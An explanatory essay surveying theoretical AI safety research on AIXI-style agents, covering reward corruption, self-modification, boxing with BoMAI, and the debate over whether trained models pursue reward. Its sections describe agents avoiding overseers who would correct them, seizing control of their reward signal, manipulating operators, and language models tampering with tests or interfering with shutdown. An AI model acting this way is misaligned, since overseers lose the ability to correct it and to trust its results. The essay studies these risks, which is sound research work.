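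Death has a value of 0, so if rewards run from 0 to 1, it is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death whenever it can expect any reward. Subtracting 1 from every reward would normally change nothing, because every option would lose the same amount, but the value of death stays at 0. An option that was worth 0.6 is now worth −0.4, so the agent prefers to die. The authors suggest that negative rewards could act as a tripwire, making an agent destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They admit that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

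AIXI must also learn how dangerous its environment is, but its own survival leads it to underestimate the danger. Suppose it considers two environments that are identical except that one carries a 10% risk of death at every step. Each step that AIXI survives multiplies the relative weight of the dangerous environment by 0.9, so after 20 steps that weight has fallen to about 12% of its starting value. Only dying would be evidence for the dangerous environment, and AIXI cannot learn from its own death. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

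### Agents that can change their own goals

An agent with access to its own code could change its goal as well as protect it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The program can type a command instead of a move to replace its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, with one that always returns the maximum. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates its plans.

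A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then, so it changes its function to one that any result would satisfy. An "ignorant" agent uses its current function but plans as if it will always choose actions the way it does now. It sees no difference between modifying itself and staying the same, and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its current function but foresees how a modification would change its later behaviour. If it wants to win at chess, it leaves the function alone, because a future self satisfied with any result would lose.

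Everitt and his co-authors proved that a realistic agent modifies itself only in harmless ways, provided that it knows which of its actions modify it and that these modifications do not otherwise affect what it observes. Such an agent also resists designers who want to correct a badly chosen goal, as Hutter, Quarel and Catt fear in their textbook. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

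### When the reward itself is wrong

The chess program could also keep its goal and alter the chessboard software to report wins that never happened. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models such cases by separating the true reward from the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower shorts out its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reading.

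They proved that if there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, every agent has a worst-case shortfall at least half as large as that of the worst possible agent. For each world there is a mirror world in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption hides the difference, so the agent observes the same things in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to a fixed total, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. The robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for, say, baking cakes.

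An agent that tries to maximise true reward can do almost as badly as possible, even if it knows that only a few situations are corrupt and its world has no traps. This is because it learns about the reward of each situation only while it is in that situation. The paper therefore proposes "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about a situation from elsewhere, for example from a person's evaluation of it.

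Suppose an agent knows that at most one of two rooms corrupts the information it receives there. If it is told in both rooms that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, this must be true, because a falsehood told in both would require both to be corrupt. An agent that observed the same values, but saw each room's reward only from inside that room, could not rule out that both are worth 0 or that both are worth 1. More generally, if at most q situations are corrupt, a majority vote finds a situation's true reward when the agent receives information about it from more than 2q situations. The vote does not help if the evaluator makes the same mistake everywhere.

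An agent's reward can be corrupted by accident, but in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised until 2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues asked when an agent has a reason to corrupt it. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that computes the reward, from tampering with its inputs. Their main example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the function's settings itself by stepping on certain cells.

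| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises observed reward | Changes the settings to reward both objects, then collects both |
| Uses its current reward function and foresees how later changes would alter its actions | Avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores the effect of later changes on its actions | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds |
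| Tries to learn what the user really wants | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Uses the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy | Predicts that function and collects diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user is the realistic agent from the 2016 paper. The agent that ignores later changes to its reward function plans like the ignorant agent. That indifference looked like a defect in 2016, but here it lets the user correct the agent. It also means the agent will not protect its reward function from accidents.

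These remedies depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read it, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. An agent that learns the user's wishes never observes the true reward, so its designer must give it a correct account of how the user's feedback relates to those wishes. Such an agent may also be too eager to learn, and Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

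### Keeping the agent in a box

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter limited what an agent could gain by tampering. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019, published at a conference in 2020), they state that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power to control its reward. Their alternative, BoMAI (boxed myopic AI), works in a sealed room with a human operator who gives it rewards. It maximizes only the current episode's rewards, and opening the door ends the episode. Power over the outside world is therefore useless to it, because any plan that requires the operator to leave the room would bring rewards only after the episode had ended.

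The argument works only if BoMAI believes this, but it might instead believe that events after the door opens somehow affect its reward. Its designers gave it a prior that penalises world-models for the memory they use, and they assumed that a model with this mistake needs more memory because it must also represent the outside world. Under their assumptions, BoMAI in the limit earns at least as much reward as a human who explores on its behalf, and has no ambitions outside the room. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal arguments about BoMAI's behaviour before it reaches that limit, and concedes that the algorithm is not practical. BoMAI also still has a reason to manipulate the operator inside the room.

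In 2022 Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the worry about AIXI to advanced agents in general, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They imagine a box that displays a number measuring how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that its reward is the number on the box, or that it is whatever number the camera sees. It can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If this works, the agent has a reason to keep control of the camera and to stop anyone who might interfere. The argument relies on six assumptions:

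- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about how its world works.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended over the goal of controlling the signal.
- Testing which hypothesis is right costs it little.
- If no theoretical argument rules out taking over the reward, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
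- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

This is an argument about what is likely, not a theorem. The assumption about bias can be challenged, because designers might find a training method that favours the intended goal, and researchers dispute whether today's trained models seek reward at all. The assumption about feasibility is also weak, since failing to find a proof that something is impossible is poor evidence that a particular machine can do it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne mention short horizons and pessimism among the possible ways to avoid the problem. They also argue that a robot built to serve human preferences, like the one in the off-switch game, could fail similarly if it learned those preferences only approximately. It might conclude that people want the recorded signal of their approval, and then take control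 of the recording.

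## Do these results tell us anything about the AI systems people build?

Nobody can build most of the agents in these proofs, so applying the theorems to real machines requires a further argument. Hutter, Quarel and Catt point to space flight, where idealised models came before rockets. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* similarly treats AIXI-like agents as exploratory engineering, the analysis of designs that nobody can build yet. Another argument relies on the theorems' generality. If every agent that meets some standard has a certain flaw, engineers cannot remove the flaw without giving up the standard.

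Hutter describes the 2024 keynote as informal but adds that "all claims are backed up by rigorous math". The mathematics covers AIXI and its variants, but it does not show that machines built in other ways behave like them. It also leaves gaps for AIXI itself. In the talk, Hutter conjectured that an agent that had taken control of its own reward would still act to preserve itself and acquire resources, and he invited students to prove or refute this.

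### Testing the argument on exploration

The group's theorem on exploration is a good test of the argument from generality. It shows that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment keeps trying everything it can, however dangerous. No computable agent meets that standard, so the theorem doesn't apply to any machine that anyone will build. Engineers avoid its conclusion by building agents for fewer environments.

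The proof is still relevant to those agents because its comparison with a twin environment, where one more attempt would bring lasting reward, works for any smaller collection of environments that contains such twins. To get a guarantee across the whole collection, a designer must let the agent keep trying. The designer could leave the twins out, but that relies on knowledge of the world, for example that drinking bleach has no hidden benefits, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that knowledge.

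The results still support a warning about a trade-off between exploration and safety. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen introduced the result as "nothing too surprising" and suggested it as a citation for people who say that exploration is dangerous. He also applied the trade-off to science, where slowing research that might lead to a catastrophic discovery gives up knowledge for safety.

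One reader of the post compared the agent to a toddler, who would investigate electrical sockets and moving cars if nobody intervened. Adults can protect a toddler because they already know about sockets. Engineers can do something similar for a driving program by letting it crash in a simulator, but it learns only about the kinds of accident the simulator reproduces.

### Approximations and time

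*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) calls AIXI computationally infeasible. Hutter wrote in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI is "more a theory or formal definition" than an algorithm. Uncomputable definitions can still be useful. Hutter notes in the abstract of a University of Cambridge talk, *Applications of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2026), that Kolmogorov complexity, which is also uncomputable, led to practical methods for choosing between statistical models by the length of the description they give.

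In the abstract of another talk, published by AIML (2025), an AI institute in Adelaide, Hutter makes the stronger claim that the theory reduces all conceptual problems of AI to purely computational ones. This is doubtful for safety problems, because a system that approximates AIXI well most of the time might differ from it in the cases that matter for safety.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how large such differences can be for pure prediction. They consider a predictor that is slightly worse than the ideal mixture of all environments. Let η be its average extra loss, measured in bits over the whole sequence, when environments come up as often as the prior says they should. They proved that in an environment with prior weight w, the predictor's expected total squared error is at most about

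1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

Suppose η is 0.01 bits and the environment has a weight of one in a million. The first term then adds about 22 to the bound, and the second adds about 11,000, all of it from the imperfect approximation. Averaged over all environments, the extra error is only on the order of η.

A simple example proves that errors can get this large. A predictor could match the ideal mixture except after one opening sequence, which the mixture gives a one-in-a-million probability. After that opening, the predictor's next 10,000 predictions are coin tosses. This adds at most a hundredth of a bit of error on average, because the opening almost never occurs. But in an environment that always begins that way, the predictor guesses blindly 10,000 times.

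Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can do well on benchmarks overall but badly in rare situations. Their theorem shows that a predictor with this weakness can exist, but not that ordinary training produces one. They also show that the problem shrinks if designers train more often on important but rare kinds of task, though designers would need to know in advance what those tasks are.

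Another difficulty is that most of the group's performance guarantees for agents hold only in the limit of infinite time, so Mentee might need a day or a billion years to match its mentor. The bound in the pessimistic agent's safety theorem, however, applies from the start, and the recent results of Plaut and colleagues also hold after a finite number of steps.

### Agents that are part of their world

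AIXI's calculations happen outside its environment, while a real AI system runs on hardware that its environment can damage. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant have emphasized this difference, and Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argued that it makes AIXI a bad model of a real agent. All of AIXI's hypotheses are about what causes its inputs. It can consider a program that stops, but according to Bensinger such a program represents the end of everything, not a world that continues without AIXI. An agent like this might drop an anvil on its own head, and more data or computing power would not fix the problem, because the fault is in its prior.

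One reader replied by describing an agent that runs on several machines in different places. When one machine breaks, the agent can no longer see or act there, so it can learn that losing a machine reduces its reward and start protecting the rest. This seems right, although the agent never observes the loss of its last machine. Bensinger conceded in the discussion that if AIXI eventually arrived at a conception of death, the criticism would be "very wrong". Nobody seems to have proved that AIXI would destroy itself, or that it would learn not to.

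Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried to replace such intuitions with proofs. They studied a variant called joint AIXI, which treats its actions and observations as one sequence to be explained by the same laws. Researchers had usually assumed that this approach would fail.

Joint AIXI does fail in one simple case, where the environment copies each action back to the agent, so that pressing 1 produces a 1. For some sequences of actions, its predictions never settle on this rule. These sequences have to be uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter chose them in the proof to be as unhelpful as possible. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. They also showed that a small change, rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they always add up to 1, lets it learn any deterministic environment whatever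 actions it takes. The embeddedness objection therefore identifies a real gap in the theory, but how much harm the gap does is still unclear.

Other agents are a further problem for AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains another AIXI. Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor had avoided this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. If a program consults the oracle about its own next action and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, no definite answer can be right, so the oracle answers at random.

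Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, used such oracles to build a class of agents that can each assign some probability to facing any of the others. If these agents use Thompson sampling in a game whose rules they do not know, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. A program can approximate these agents with a series of guesses that eventually stops changing, although the program can't detect when that has happened. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the reflective version of AIXI but call its unlimited computing power a serious limitation. We can learn little from such an agent about how a real one would improve itself.

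### Self-AIXI

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues replaced most of AIXI's search through possible futures with learning. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture of possible environments, as AIXI does, and a mixture of policies that might describe its own behaviour. At each step it estimates which action would bring the most reward if it then behaved as it predicts it will. It takes that action, then updates its beliefs about itself.

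A chess player could improve in the same way by asking, "Which move is best if I go on to play as I usually do?" Each move chosen this way is a little better than the player's usual move, and the player's habits improve to match. But the method can get stuck. Someone who always plays badly after sacrificing a queen will correctly judge every queen sacrifice to be a mistake, and will never discover that better play afterwards would have won.

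The main theorem is that Self-AIXI's expected reward, calculated using its own mixture of environments, comes to match AIXI's. This requires two assumptions. First, Self-AIXI's actual policy must be among the policies it considers, which is awkward because the policy depends on that collection. Second, the agent must be "sensible off-policy", which rules out cases like the chess player's. The agent's shortfall is the difference between the best possible value and its own value. If the agent took whichever next action led to the largest shortfall, the average shortfall would have to be only slightly larger than after its own choice. When each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, it would have to be less than about 11% larger.

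Catt and colleagues conjecture, but did not prove, that the second assumption holds except in exotic cases. To show that the two agents do equally well in the true environment, they must also assume that Self-AIXI comes to predict correctly what would happen if it acted like AIXI. The abstract mentions none of these conditions. In the experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in the other two.

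The paper also gives reasons for comparing Self-AIXI with AIXI instead of proving that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal. One is that asymptotically optimal agents "die with certainty", which again leaves out the conditions of the exploration theorem.

Later work has dealt with both assumptions of the main theorem. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent whose own policy is among those it considers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call the off-policy condition ad hoc and prove a slightly weaker kind of optimality for Self-AIXI without it. They also present AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment. It learns to predict how much reward will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Much of practical reinforcement learning works roughly this way, and Catt's thesis had listed the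 lack of a universal agent of this kind as an open problem.

AIQI brings the theory closer to practice but reintroduces the danger of exploration. It has the same probability of acting at random at every step. Suppose it has two actions, one of which would always destroy it, and it acts at random 1% of the time. It then has at least a 0.5% chance of taking the fatal action at each step, so its chance of surviving a thousand steps is less than 1%. Neither AIQI's guarantee nor Inq's rules this out.

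Catt and colleagues claim some safety advantages for Self-AIXI. Its beliefs about the world are separate from its beliefs about itself, so people could inspect them separately. They also recommend large language models as predictors for agents of this kind, but concede that the theoretical guarantees and the claims about interpretability no longer hold if the self-predictor is a black box. The version someone might build, with a large language model predicting its own actions, would therefore lose the properties that are supposed to make Self-AIXI safer.

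### Training networks on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, including Catt, tried to bring neural networks closer to Solomonoff's ideal predictor. A network trained on sequences from many sources learns to identify the source of a sequence and predict accordingly. If the sources are random programs, the network is large enough and training works perfectly, the network should predict as Solomonoff's method does.

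They wrote a simple programming language with seven instructions and ran random programs in it for up to 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and at most 256 symbols of output. They trained five kinds of network, in three sizes each, on about 64 million sequences per network. For comparison, they trained networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and on random sequences for which the best possible predictor is known.

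Larger networks generally did better. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and the largest one matched the best possible predictor almost exactly on sequences where that predictor is known. It failed on sequences four times as long as those it had trained on, where an LSTM, an older type of network, did better. On the output of random programs, all the networks had a lower loss than an estimated upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss. That estimate was loose, so this does not show that they were close to ideal.

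Grau-Moya and colleagues mainly hope that training on random programs will help with other tasks. Transformers trained this way became somewhat more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, but the researchers call the increase small. They say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal in Solomonoff's sense. They also suggest that large language models' ability to pick up new tasks from a few examples could be a sign that these models roughly approximate Solomonoff's method.

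Some evidence fits that suggestion. A good predictor can compress data by giving short codes to whatever it expects. Hutter, Catt and others reported in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% of their original size and speech recordings to 16.4%. The specialised formats compressed them less, with PNG reducing the images to 58.5% and FLAC reducing the speech to 30.3%.

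But *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that any sufficiently general predictor exploits visible regularities, whether or not it weighs programs by their length. Good compression is therefore "compatible with, but not diagnostic of" Solomonoff's method. This seems correct, so better benchmark scores alone cannot show whether language models approximate that method.

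### Do trained systems pursue reward?

Even a perfect predictor would be only half of AIXI. The other half chooses actions to maximise reward, and most of the group's safety concerns are about that half. Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* disputes that training produces anything like it. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever the network was doing when it succeeded. A network trained this way may never represent reward, let alone pursue it, just as a person can enjoy sweet food without caring about the evolutionary process that produced the taste for it.

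Results about AIXI, Self-AIXI and AIQI cannot answer Turner's objection, because each of these agents chooses the action with the highest expected reward by definition. The group's experiments cannot answer it either, because the researchers programmed their agents to seek reward and placed the hazards in the small grids themselves. The experiments illustrate the theorems but don't show what a trained network would learn to seek. The 2022 argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne does address the objection, but it assumes an agent that is already trying to work out what it should maximise.

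Language models trained by reinforcement learning to write code have sometimes gamed their rewards by tampering with the tests that score them, or by writing programs that pass the tests without solving the problem. The formal work predicts this behavior for an agent that expects a higher reward from cheating. Turner's account also predicts it, because training strengthens any trick that has raised the score.

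The two explanations make different predictions about unfamiliar opportunities. An agent that plans for reward should use a new way of raising its score as soon as it understands it and expects to gain from it, even if training never rewarded anything similar. A network with reinforced habits should mostly repeat tricks that resemble the old ones. Both explanations fit cheating on tests like those used in training, so such cheating does not show that a model plans for reward, though it does support the warning that a model can earn high reward without doing the intended task. Cases in which language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down are also ambiguous, because a model might be protecting its reward, trying to finish its task or imitating stories about machines.

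Only experiments on trained models can distinguish between these explanations, and Leike now mainly does this kind of work at Anthropic. He has also continued to contribute to the theory, as a co-author of the 2025 paper on agents that can model one another, which extends work he published in 2016.
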